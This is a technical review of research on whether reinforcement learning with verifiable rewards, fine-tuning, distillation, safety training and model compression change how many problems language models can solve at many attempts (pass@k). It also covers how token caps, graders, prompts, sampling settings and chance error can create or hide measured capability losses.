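Qwen2.5-7B solved 10.2% of a set of 821 olympiad-level mathematics problems on the first try. After 450 steps of reinforcement learning on similar problems, it solved 28.3%. But with 256 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 63.9%, while the original solved 69.1%. That is a net loss of about 43 problems, which can't be seen from the first-try scores alone.

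These figures come from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which argues that RLVR makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve but often leaves it able to solve fewer problems overall. The paper set off a continuing dispute about RLVR.

### Where the original model overtakes

Yue and colleagues compared open models before and after RLVR. For mathematics, they started from Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B, all base models with no training beyond pretraining. For programming and questions about images, they started from models that already had some fine-tuning. They sampled up to 128 attempts per problem on GSM8K, MATH-500 and Minerva, and up to 1,024 on AIME 2024.

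The trained models scored higher with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts. Two models known for strong AIME results started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on AIME 2024 but ended up behind.

The paper also followed one training run of Qwen2.5-7B over time:

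| Training steps | New olympiad problems: pass@1, % | pass@256, % | MATH-500: pass@1, % | pass@256, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss in coverage came later. Pass@256 also fell on the training problems, from 67.2% to 64.3%, so a failure to generalize doesn't fully explain the loss.

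In the paper's comparison of six training algorithms, three matched or slightly beat the base model at 256 attempts on the new olympiad problems, and all six slightly beat it on MATH-500. These results are more mixed than the paper's statement that base models overtake trained ones on all benchmarks. Training can therefore raise pass@1 substantially without reducing coverage, at least when the training is short.

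On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 problems, and the trained model solved 19 of those and no others. In a sample of LiveCodeBench problems, the trained model failed four that the base model had solved and solved one that it hadn't. As with pruned models, some of these changes could be due to luck.

### A loss of one problem

Verma (2026) reports the same crossing for Qwen3-14B in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. Over 200 training steps, pass@1 rose by 2.1 points, but pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. Verma calls the finding decisive for this training setup and cancelled a longer run because of it.

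The base model solved 20 of the 30 test problems within 64 attempts, and the trained model solved 19. Chance could easily cause a difference of one problem. If each model had a 1% chance of solving a particular problem on each attempt, then about a quarter of the time the base model would solve it within 64 attempts and the trained model would not.

Verma also notes that the ten problems the base model failed stayed unsolved after training. That fits the idea that RLVR adds no new abilities, but ten problems are too few to establish it. Verma acknowledges that 30 problems do not give a tight confidence interval, and that longer training with a different recipe might expand what a model can solve. The result is compatible with a small loss of coverage, no change or a small gain.

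### How training loses rare solutions

Many RLVR runs use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). For each problem, the model makes a group of attempts, often eight. A correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The algorithm then gives each attempt an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If one attempt in eight is correct, its advantage is about 2.65 and that of each wrong attempt is −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

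If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no correct one. On average, training would have to visit the problem about 13 times to get a correct attempt. Zhou (2026) argues in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* that the model may lose the rare solution before then. Updates from other problems change the same weights and make the model more confident in its usual approaches, and nothing protects the approach that occasionally works.

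On this account, the loss occurs because training samples too few attempts. If training could average over every possible attempt, it would make even very rare correct solutions more likely. The problems at risk are those the model solves only occasionally, which Zhou puts at success rates between roughly 0.2% and 10%. Problems it solves more often are safe to train on, and those it never solves have no coverage to lose.

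Zhou tested the idea by keeping the model close to its original behaviour on any problem that the base model had failed in all eight attempts. On the olympiad problems, this raised pass@256 to 73.0%, compared with 68.3% for ordinary GRPO and 69.1% for the base model. It also raised pass@1 from 25.1% to 29.0%.

These results need an independent check. The scores for the base model and for one of the three ordinary GRPO runs match those of Yue and colleagues to the decimal on both benchmarks, even though Zhou reports twice the batch size and 1,000 training steps instead of 150. The tables also conflict, since one gives an average of 201 lost problems overall and another gives 654 among the in-between problems alone. The explanation is plausible, but this experiment adds little to the evidence that coverage falls.

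Whatever makes the rare solutions rarer, their effect on the average grows with the number of attempts. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation Through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling*, show that a small change Δp in the success rate p on one problem changes pass@K on that problem by about

K × (1 − p)^(K−1) × Δp

At 256 attempts, the multiplier is about 20 for a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, and practically zero for one it solves half the time. A benchmark of two problems is enough to produce a crossing:

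| | Success rate, %: before → after | Solved within 256 attempts, %: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 50 → 70 | 100 → 100 |
| Problem B | 1 → 0.1 | 92 → 23 |
| Average | 25.5 → 35.1 | 96 → 61 |

On any single problem, pass@1 and pass@K always move in the same direction. Average pass@1 can rise while average pass@K falls only if some problems get easier for the model and others get harder, so an evaluator can look for the loss directly in the model's success rates on individual problems.

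A trained model also gives less varied answers, and a higher sampling temperature restores some variety. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its next-token choices were as random as the base model's. Its coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so reduced randomness explains only part of the loss.

Verma measured where RLVR had changed Qwen3-14B's next-token probabilities. Half of the total change fell on the 5% of tokens where the base model was least certain. This is consistent with training settling close decisions between approaches. But as with quantization, even a uniform change would look concentrated on uncertain tokens.

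### Should only valid reasoning count?

A base model may reach some of its rare correct answers through faulty reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore propose CoT-pass@K, the probability that at least one of K attempts has both a correct answer and correct, complete reasoning. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RLVR-trained version of it, and used an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model to judge the reasoning.

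By this measure, the trained model was ahead at every K up to 1,024. Yue and colleagues had tested the same trained model on AIME 2024, counting only the final answer, and found that its base model overtook it. Which model comes out ahead can therefore depend on the measure.

Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding correct answers should improve reasoning. Suppose 20% of attempts at a problem have valid reasoning, and these reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the others do so 10% of the time. The mean reward is then 0.26, and the average advantage is about +1.46 for valid reasoning and −0.36 for invalid reasoning. Training favours valid reasoning as long as it leads to the right answer more often than invalid reasoning does.

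The proof assumes that each group of attempts is large and contains both right and wrong answers. When correct solutions are very rare, this assumption usually fails because all eight attempts are wrong. Training can therefore improve a model's reasoning on most problems and still cause it to lose solutions to the hardest ones.

Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to Wen and colleagues, but the paper by Yue and colleagues already contains two kinds of evidence on the point. The researchers read the solutions to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time, and counted those with at least one valid solution:

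| Problems solved less than 5% of the time | Base model: with valid reasoning | Trained model: with valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024, without easily guessed problems | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

The researchers left out a seventh AIME problem in this group because the base model's solution skipped steps. Most of the rare successes were therefore real, although the AIME check covers very few problems.

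The other evidence comes from programming, where a lucky guess almost never passes every test. Yue and colleagues found that the base model overtook the trained model there too as the number of attempts grew, and lucky guesses cannot explain that result. But Wen and colleagues cite another team whose trained model kept its lead on a newer version of LiveCodeBench as attempts increased. The conflicting results suggest that the outcome depends on the model and how it was trained.

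Mistakes by the automatic judge could also affect the comparison. If it sometimes accepts faulty reasoning, it should help the model with more answers that are right by luck, which Wen and colleagues believe is the base model. If it rejects sound but untidy solutions, it would hurt the base model most, because a problem with only one or two valid attempts could be counted as unsolved. Wen and colleagues checked the judge by hand and considered it reliable.

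### When training adds solutions

In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied RLVR to a trillion-parameter base model. Early in training, coverage (measured by pass@1024) rose and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They conclude that the model first discovers solutions and later learns to produce them more reliably.

Some of the problems newly solved during the early rise may already have been within the model's ability, but not within its usual format or response length. The base model rarely wrote out its steps, and training rewarded a fixed answer format as well as correct answers. Training also raised the limit on response length in stages, from 4,000 tokens to 64,000. Tang and colleagues describe pretraining as a rigid upper bound on what RLVR can reach.

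Like Zhou, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) starts from the obstacle that standard RLVR has nothing to reinforce when every attempt at a problem fails. It proposes a curriculum that selects and orders problems to help the model reach solutions it would not find otherwise.

Training might also add more when a model can use tools, because an attempt can then bring in new information. Zhai, Shao and colleagues studied this in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) using pass@(k,T), the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt may use a tool up to T times. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, a model must first search for the director's name and then for that person's nationality. If each attempt allows only one search, more attempts cannot make up for the missing second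 search.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to search a small set of paragraphs, using 200 questions. One version learned by reinforcement learning and another by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example solutions. These are the numbers of problems out of 100 that each version solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five searches per attempt:

| Task | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
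|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 84 | 89 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 85 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 73 |

On the dependent searches, reinforcement learning produced the reverse of the crossing that Yue and colleagues found. The trained model's pass@1 was slightly lower than the original model's, 33.5% against 36.3%, but it was ahead from about four attempts onward. This advantage appeared only when the model could search at least twice.

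The gain is the net result of five newly solved problems and one lost. If training had no effect and each change were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning on search questions also raised the mathematics result by five problems, although the training contained no mathematics, so changes of this size may well be noise. The difference between the two training methods is better supported. On the dependent searches, the model trained with reinforcement learning solved nine problems that the fine-tuned model did not, and missed only one that the fine-tuned model solved.

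Zhai and colleagues say that the original model could not have solved the new problems with any number of attempts, but testing it with 64 attempts cannot show that. They attribute the gain to training that shifts probability towards useful strategies the model already had. If so, the original model would probably have solved some of these problems with more attempts.

The mathematics row does not settle the dispute about RLVR either, because it measures whether learning to search changes mathematical ability, while Yue and colleagues trained their models on mathematics.

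### Fine-tuning on examples

Supervised fine-tuning can narrow a model even more sharply. Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, trained Llama 3 8B on 12,000 competition mathematics problems and tested it on 500 others. An epoch is one pass through the training problems:

| Epoch | pass@1, % | pass@16, % | pass@256, % | pass@4,000, % (approx. k) |
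|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 30.0 | 65.2 | 82.5 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 31.4 | 64.5 | 80.0 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 28.7 | 54.5 | 79.2 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 22.9 | 44.5 | 63.0 |

Anyone who chose a version by pass@1 would pick the fourth epoch, although its coverage at 256 attempts was almost a third lower than the first epoch's.

The standard training loss rewards the model for giving the example answer as much probability as possible. Over the four epochs, the model became increasingly confident in its top answer to each test problem, but only a small share of its confident answers were right, so more sampling mostly repeated the same mistakes. Easy training problems contributed most to this overconfidence. Near the end of the first epoch, further training on the easiest ones already reduced coverage.

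Chen and colleagues prove that how confident a model should be depends on how many attempts the user will make. The model should put all its probability on the answer most likely to be right if there is one attempt, but spread it over several plausible answers if there are many. They therefore changed the loss to optimize coverage at a chosen number of attempts, which kept confidence lower.

The models in this table answered without written reasoning. Their high coverage after one epoch partly reflects a broad spread of plausible guesses, so the later decline is not clear evidence that they lost reasoning ability. The results do show that ordinary fine-tuning can raise pass@1 and lower coverage without reinforcement learning.

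A fine-tuned model may also keep two methods but use only one on a given problem. Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan (2025), in *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling*, trained models on a number puzzle with two search methods. One follows a line of calculation to its end before trying another, and the other explores several lines side by side. On many problems the trained models used one method almost every time, and training on equal numbers of examples of each method did not fully correct this.

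Suppose only one method works on a problem, and it succeeds 20% of the time. If the model uses that method in 1% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts succeeds is 12%. If it uses the method in half of its attempts, the chance is 99.9%. Wu and colleagues split attempts evenly between methods, either by training a separate model for each method or by training one model to switch methods based on a label in the prompt. With separate models, pass@1024 rose by up to 8 points on ordinary puzzles and up to 20 points on puzzles where only one method worked well.

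They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on long solutions from two different teacher models. With attempts split between the two teachers' styles, 256 attempts reached the same coverage as 1,024 after ordinary fine-tuning. So low coverage after fine-tuning can reflect a poor spread of attempts, even when the training data contain the methods needed.

### Learning from a teacher

Distillation from a stronger teacher can teach a model solutions that it rarely or never produced before. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on long solutions from DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model had clearly higher coverage than the base model at every number of attempts they tested.

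In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own attempts, and the teacher supplies the probabilities it would have given to each next token. Training moves the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. Ge and colleagues tested this with eight pairs of student and teacher. Pass@1 rose in all eight, but coverage at the largest number of attempts depended on the task:

| Task | Pairs | Change in coverage, points |
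|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | −7.9, −4.0, −2.5, +4.3 |
| Programming | 2 | +7.2, +17.8 |
| Factual questions | 2 | +8.9, +8.5 |

On AIME 2024, the mathematics student-teacher pair with the largest average loss gained 7.8 points in pass@1, but its coverage at 1,024 attempts fell by 16.7 points, a net loss of five problems. Four other versions of the method also raised pass@1 with the same student and teacher, and several reduced coverage at 1,024 attempts.

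A narrow teacher doesn't seem enough to explain the lost coverage. All three pairs that lost coverage used teachers trained with reinforcement learning, but so did two pairs that gained it, the fourth mathematics pair and one of the programming pairs. Ge and colleagues also prove that coverage can fall even when the teacher is more accurate than the student on every problem. The student uses the same weights for all problems, so an update that brings it closer to the teacher on one problem can make it worse on another.

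They also propose a way to predict, before training, which of two teachers will lead to higher pass@K. The method compares how strongly each teacher favors the student's correct attempts over its wrong ones, giving more weight to the problems that matter at the planned number of attempts. It picked the better teacher in 148 of 177 comparisons.

### Safety training

Safety training can also reduce a model's reasoning ability. *Safety Tax* (2025) found that training models to reason at length made them less safe, and that subsequent safety training restored their safety but weakened their reasoning. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that other researchers found a better balance between the two when the safety examples contained shorter reasoning, and that one method protects reasoning by freezing the weights that matter most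 to it.

*SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as the drop in reasoning performance after safety training. A drop in a single score could mean that the model can no longer solve some problems, solves them less reliably, or now refuses or cuts short some harmless ones. Measuring the refusal rate and the success rate on each problem over many attempts would separate these causes.

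## Which measurement choices can create or hide a loss?

Removing a tenth of Qwen3.6's layers lowers its AIME 2026 score by 22 points with a limit of 8,192 tokens per attempt and by 26 points with a limit of 16,384, even though the pruned model is the same in both tests. Graders, prompts and sampling settings can also change the size of a measured loss, and some of them can make a model appear to have lost capability when it hasn't.

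### Token caps

A modified model that writes more will hit the token cap more often, so its score can fall even if it could still solve the problems. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), 59.2% of attempts hit a 256-token cap, and accuracy was 51.55%. Doubling the cap to 512 tokens reduced that share to 3.0% and raised accuracy to 92.04%. Doubling it again raised accuracy by about one point.

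Suppose a modified model solved the same problems as its reference model but needed twice as many tokens for each. At a cap of 512 tokens, it would score about 52%, 40 points behind the reference model. At a cap of 1,024, the gap would shrink to about one point.

The obvious check is to raise the cap and test both models again. Song and Zheng did this for Qwen3.6 on AIME 2026:

| Removed | pass@1, %: 8K cap → 16K cap | Attempts that hit the cap, % | Gap to original, points |
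|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original) | 69.6 → 75.9 | 20.1 → 0.1 | – |
| 30% of experts | 65.9 → 73.6 | 22.8 → 0.1 | 3.7 → 2.2 |
| 10% of feed-forward width | 60.6 → 66.8 | 24.4 → 0.2 | 9.1 → 9.0 |
| 10% of layers | 48.1 → 49.5 | 10.5 → 0.4 | 21.6 → 26.4 |
| 30% of feed-forward width | 22.2 → 23.5 | 42.5 → 15.1 | 47.4 → 52.4 |
| 30% of layers | 0.4 → 0.4 | 92.9 → 93.0 | 69.3 → 75.5 |

Raising the cap added 7.7 points to the score of the model with fewer experts and 6.2 to the original's, so the lower cap had caused only 1.5 points of the 3.7-point gap. In the last three rows, the lower cap had hidden part of the loss because it reduced the original model's score but made little difference to models that mostly failed anyway.

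A high truncation rate doesn't show that the cap caused the loss. With 30% of its layers removed, the model hit the cap in 93% of attempts and gained nothing from a higher one. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) similarly found that doubling the cap from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens left a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's truncation rate about the same, because most attempts that passed the first cap also passed the second.

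*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) proposes a bound on the effect of truncation that needs no second run. The bound is the truncation rate times the difference in success rate between finished and unfinished attempts. For the original Qwen3.6 at the lower cap, this gives 0.201 × 0.87, or about 17.5 points. The actual gain with the higher cap was 6.2 points, so only about three in ten of the unfinished attempts became correct, compared with 87% of those that had finished within the lower cap. The unfinished attempts were probably on harder problems.

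Scores at the low-budget end of a test-time scaling curve can also depend on how a model responds to having its reasoning interrupted, which may have little to do with how well it reasons. *Broken Chains* (2026) cut the reasoning of four commercial models on AIME problems to a fraction of its usual length. At 10% of that length, Grok still solved 83% of the problems, while the OpenAI and DeepSeek models solved none. Gemini solved 67% with no reasoning but only 17% with truncated reasoning.

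### Leaving out unfinished attempts

An evaluator might try to remove the effect of the cap by averaging over finished attempts only. But this drops different problems for each model. Song and Zheng list how every AIME attempt by Qwen3.6 ended at the 8,192-token cap, which allows a comparison of the two averages:

| Layers removed | Attempts that finished, % | Correct, % of all attempts | Correct, % of finished attempts |
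|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9 | 69.6 | 87.1 |
| 30% | 7.1 | 0.37 | 5.1 |
| 40% | 16.4 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 50% | 45.5 | 0.003 | 0.007 |

When Song and Zheng removed 30% of the model's layers, it kept about 0.5% of the original's accuracy over all attempts but almost 6% over finished ones. A falling truncation rate is not a sign of recovery. As they removed more layers, the model finished more often, but nearly all of its finished answers were wrong.

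Even in undamaged models, the treatment of unfinished answers can greatly affect measured accuracy. When *The Coupling Tax* (2026) capped GSM8K attempts at 512 tokens, 99.0% of finished attempts were correct, compared with 31.8% of unfinished ones. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026), GPT-5 ran out of tokens on 3% to 25% of binary addition problems, depending on the input format. This happened most often on numbers of intermediate length, so accuracy dipped there and rose again for longer numbers. Leaving out the unfinished answers would have raised accuracy by up to 58 percentage points at some lengths.

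Liou and colleagues counted every unfinished answer as wrong, because leniency would have favoured the versions that ran out of tokens most often. They set each token cap near the 99th percentile of the lengths at which the reference model finished, which may be too low for a version that writes more. The 12.5-point loss of their 4-bit Nemotron model therefore includes the effect of the cap. On questions that both versions finished, the loss was 2.8 points, but this comparison leaves out many of the harder questions. The loss of ability is probably between the two figures.

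Average answer length also depends on whether unfinished answers are counted. When Song and Zheng removed three-quarters of the experts from the 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, its average LiveCodeBench answer became longer, but the average among finished answers became shorter. More of the long answers had hit the length cap, so they were not counted as finished.

### Grouping problems by length

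To find out whether damage grows with reasoning length, an evaluator has to sort problems into short and long ones. Sorting by the length of the modified model's own output is misleading because a damaged model often produces long output when it fails. Its failures on short problems would then be counted in the long group, and the damage would seem to affect only long reasoning.

Liou and colleagues avoided this by sorting the questions by the length of the reference model's answers. They ran the reference model again to measure its accuracy in each group. Every answer that hit the cap in the first run counted as long, so using that run for accuracy would have put all of its unfinished answers in the longest group.

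Sorting by the reference model's output length still leaves a link between length and difficulty. In the same experiments, the reference models' accuracy fell by 21 to 50 points from the shortest group to the longest on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. The relevant measure is therefore the accuracy gap between the two models within each group.

### Healthy models that gain nothing from thinking

A flat curve suggests damage only if the reference model's curve rises on the same problems. The reference curve often doesn't rise on factual questions. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 unmodified reasoning models without access to outside sources. The three benchmarks included SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and FRAMES, which requires combining several facts.

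Longer reasoning brought no consistent gain for most models. OpenAI's o4-mini produced more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest effort setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy barely changed. GPT-5 gained 3 to 5 points on FRAMES between low and medium effort but did not improve further at high effort. Zhao and colleagues argue that computation alone cannot supply a fact the model doesn't contain and cannot infer from the question.

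Two Gemini 2.5 models showed the clearest gains, improving by more than 6 points on SimpleQA when their thinking budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gains to the fact that smaller budgets often ran out before the models had finished reasoning.

Accuracy on factual questions also depends on how readily a model guesses. Most of the models had instructions to say "I don't know" when unsure. At higher effort, the open model gpt-oss-20b gave many more wrong answers on SimpleQA, and 95% of the additional wrong answers were to questions it had declined to answer at lower effort. If compression made a model more or less willing to guess, its accuracy could change even if it knew the same facts.

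Longer reasoning can lower the accuracy of an undamaged model. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks to provoke this in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. In one task, the model read that it had an apple and an orange, along with irrelevant statements about probabilities, and had to say how many fruits it had. Claude Opus 4 was right nearly 100% of the time with little or no reasoning, but only 85% to 90% of the time with long reasoning.

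The result also depended on how the experimenters varied the length of reasoning. When they drew five answers per question and ranked them by length, DeepSeek R1's accuracy with five distracting statements fell from 70% for the shortest answers to 30% for the longest. It did not fall like this when they asked the model for more or less reasoning. The longest of the ranked answers may be the ones in which the model had already gone wrong.

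Gema and colleagues found that accuracy on ordinary arithmetic tests, including GSM8K, stayed high as reasoning grew longer. Inverse scaling is therefore unlikely to explain a falling curve on standard mathematics benchmarks, but an evaluator who uses new or unusual tasks needs to measure the reference model's curve first.

### Graders and answer formats

Lian and colleagues report that Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, scored 0% on LiveCodeBench before quantization. They attribute this score to a mismatch between the model's output and the format the test software required. The quantized versions scored 0% or 1%, so the benchmark could not show any loss from quantization.

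The zeros on LiveCodeBench also made the average loss look smaller. With 3-bit GPTQ weights, Phi-4's average over six reasoning benchmarks fell by 9.7 points. Without LiveCodeBench, the average would have fallen by 11.7 points.

Partial faults are harder to notice. The full-precision Phi-4 model scored 73% on AIME but only 44% on GSM8K's grade-school problems, which suggests that the software misread many correct answers there too. In the same tests, Qwen3-4B's LiveCodeBench score rose from 15% to 34% after 3-bit quantization with ParoQuant, which is unlikely to reflect a real improvement in programming.

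A grader can also bias a comparison between versions of a model. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a multiple-choice test that asked for the answer on its own line. The scoring software ignored that line and took the last option mentioned in the response. When a model gave the right answer and then explained why the other options were wrong, the software could record one of those wrong options as its answer. On one test, this gave a fine-tuned model a false advantage of 29.8 points because it wrote less than the models it was compared with. Pruned models that keep writing after a valid answer would lose points in the same way.

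Scores can also drop when the chat template, the set of markers that separates the user's words from the model's, differs from the one used in training. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) found that a family of re-uploaded model copies came with the wrong template. The error lowered scores by about 5 points on multiple-choice questions and 6 on free-form ones, but by 8 to 10 on questions that required two linked steps. An evaluator who compared a compressed copy from such a source with the developer's original could mistake this drop for a hidden capability loss, especially since it grows with the number of steps.

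Grading rules can also differ within one study. In Song and Zheng's Minerva tests, the Gemma evaluations did not all treat equivalent percentage answers the same way. In tests of some layer-pruned models, any answer that took the grader more than two hours to check scored zero, even if it was right. Song and Zheng therefore warn that comparisons across these conditions do not isolate the effect of pruning.

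### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A grader that checks only the final answer will accept a correct answer reached by luck. One AIME 2026 problem asks how many ordered lists of seven numbers, each 1, 2 or 3, meet two conditions on divisibility by 3. Qwen3.6 with a quarter of its experts removed gave the correct answer, 393, once in 2,048 attempts, and Song and Zheng checked the working.

The model had chosen a valid method, which requires adding three intermediate values:

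| | First value | Second value | Third value | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 567 | −189 | 297 | 675 |
| Model's working | 567 | 54 | 54 | 675 |

The model dropped the same term from the second and third calculations. This made one value 243 too high and the other 243 too low, so the errors cancelled and the final answer was right. The model then repeated the mistake when it checked its work. This response added 3.3 percentage points to the model's coverage of the 30 problems. The case doesn't show how common such errors are or whether pruning caused this one.

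Random guessing can raise coverage even more. Guessing random integers would cover about 87% of AIME problems within 2,048 attempts, but only 3% within 32. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at 32 attempts partly because more attempts give flawed reasoning more chances to reach a right answer. But 32 attempts are too few to tell a rare ability from a lost one, as the tests of layer-pruned models showed.

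The success thresholds that Dragoi and colleagues proposed limit the effect of luck even with many attempts. With G(τ) as the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts, they prove that

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) G(τ) dτ

Pass@k is therefore a weighted average of G over all thresholds, and the weight shifts towards lower thresholds as k grows. At k = 32, 95% of the weight falls on thresholds below about 9%. At k = 2,048, 95% falls on thresholds below about 0.15%, so a success rate of 0.1% from guessing can raise pass@k substantially. Plotting G itself shows how much of a model's coverage comes from such rare successes.

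If the reference model's G curve is at least as high as the modified model's at every threshold, the reference model's pass@k is also at least as high for every k.

### Prompts that switch thinking off

Asking a model not to think may affect two versions differently. Lian and colleagues added such an instruction to 100 MBPP programming problems and tested two quantized versions of Qwen3-4B:

| Version | Accuracy, %: normal prompt → "do not think" | Mean reasoning tokens |
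|---|---|---|
| 4-bit GPTQ | 90 → 90 | 5,380 → 4,496 |
| 3-bit GPTQ | 88 → 83 | 9,704 → 7,494 |

The gap between the versions grew from 2 points to 7, although a change of five problems out of 100 could be chance. Both versions kept writing thousands of tokens of reasoning, so the instruction did not switch thinking off. When Song and Zheng compared several Qwen3.5 models, they used a prompt template for getting answers without thinking, and they caution that different releases may respond to it differently.

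If thinking is really off during a test, the test may miss a capability loss. Liou and colleagues found almost no loss on RULER, whose standard protocol disables thinking. But their 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model with a single 4-bit copy of its state lost 31.3 points on GPQA-Diamond, where it reasoned at length.

### Sampling settings

A temperature that suits the reference model may not suit the modified one. Song and Zheng ran a pruned GLM-4.7-Flash, with half of its experts removed, at five temperatures. As the temperature rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the pruned model's AIME pass@1 fell from 21.2% to 15.9%, while its coverage rose from 26 problems to 28. The original model scored 32.5% at the default temperature of 0.7. The pruned model therefore lost 35% to 51% of the original's accuracy, depending on the temperature used for the pruned model. Song and Zheng did not run the original at the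 other temperatures, so its best score could be higher than 32.5%.

Penalties on repeated words can do much more harm. With a repetition penalty of 1.10, the original GLM model's AIME score fell to zero, and nearly every attempt hit the cap. The original Qwen3.6 stayed within a point of its normal score even with a penalty of 1.15. Because these penalties can harm even an original model, the harm they did to Wang and colleagues' layer-pruned models is weak evidence that pruning damaged them.

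A milder penalty on hesitation words can reverse the ranking of two models. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model averaged 63.5% at full precision and 65.2% with 4-bit GPTQ weights. With the penalty, the full-precision model rose to 66.7% and the 4-bit model fell to 63.8%. Both changes are close to the size of random variation, so neither ranking is well established.

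Some evaluators, including Lian and colleagues, set the temperature to zero to remove chance from the comparison, but scores can still vary because computers round intermediate results differently when the hardware or the number of simultaneous requests changes. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) ran models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. With 16-bit BF16 arithmetic, the standard deviation of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's AIME 2024 accuracy reached 9 points, and response lengths differed by up to 9,000 tokens. With 32-bit arithmetic, the variation in accuracy nearly disappeared.

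Quantizing saves memory, so a quantized model often runs on fewer processors or in larger batches than the original. The change in hardware or batch size alone could look like lost accuracy or token inflation. Outputs can differ even on one machine. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) gave three models pairs of identical prompts at temperature zero, and only 100 of 180 pairs produced identical text.

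### Equal attempts, tokens or computation?

Comparing two models at the same number of attempts shows what each can still solve, but one may use many more tokens than the other. When Song and Zheng removed 30% of Gemma's feed-forward width, its average Minerva answer grew from 1,021 tokens to 5,046. Twenty attempts by the pruned model therefore used about as many tokens as 99 by the original, a difference that comparing their pass@20 scores would ignore.

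Pruning can reduce the computation needed per token, so equal tokens do not mean equal computation either. With 30% of its feed-forward width removed, Qwen3.6 wrote 24% more tokens per AIME attempt but used 12% fewer parameters for each one. Multiplying the two gives about 10% more computation per attempt. This rough estimate leaves out the computation for reading the prompt and the growing computation for attention in long answers.

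Lowering the token cap is a poor way to equalize token use. Zeng and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason more briefly. Two trained versions used about 2,000 tokens per answer and averaged 61.0% and 62.3%. The original model scored 62.4% with a cap of 8,000 tokens. With a cap of 2,048, it also averaged about 2,000 tokens, but its score fell to 31.9% because 93.3% of its attempts hit the cap. An evaluator who compared the models at equal average length would have attributed a gain of about 30 points to the training, although it had only shortened the answers.

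The size of the budget can also change which model scores higher. Song and Zheng compared two Qwen3.6 models, the first with 80% of its experts removed and the second with half of its experts, a tenth of its layers and a fifth of its feed-forward width removed. On AIME, the second model was ahead at 64 attempts per problem, but at 2,048 attempts the first had solved 27 problems and the second had solved 25.

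## How many problems and samples does a sound comparison need?

If a model solves half of AIME's 30 problems with one attempt at each, its score has a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or about 9 percentage points. Many reported losses and gains in modified models are smaller than that. More attempts at each problem remove only part of the error, but testing the original and modified models on the same problems can remove much of the rest.

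### Two sources of chance error

A score depends on which problems happen to be in the test and on which attempts the model happens to make. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two:

total variance = variance of success rates across problems + average variance among attempts at the same problem

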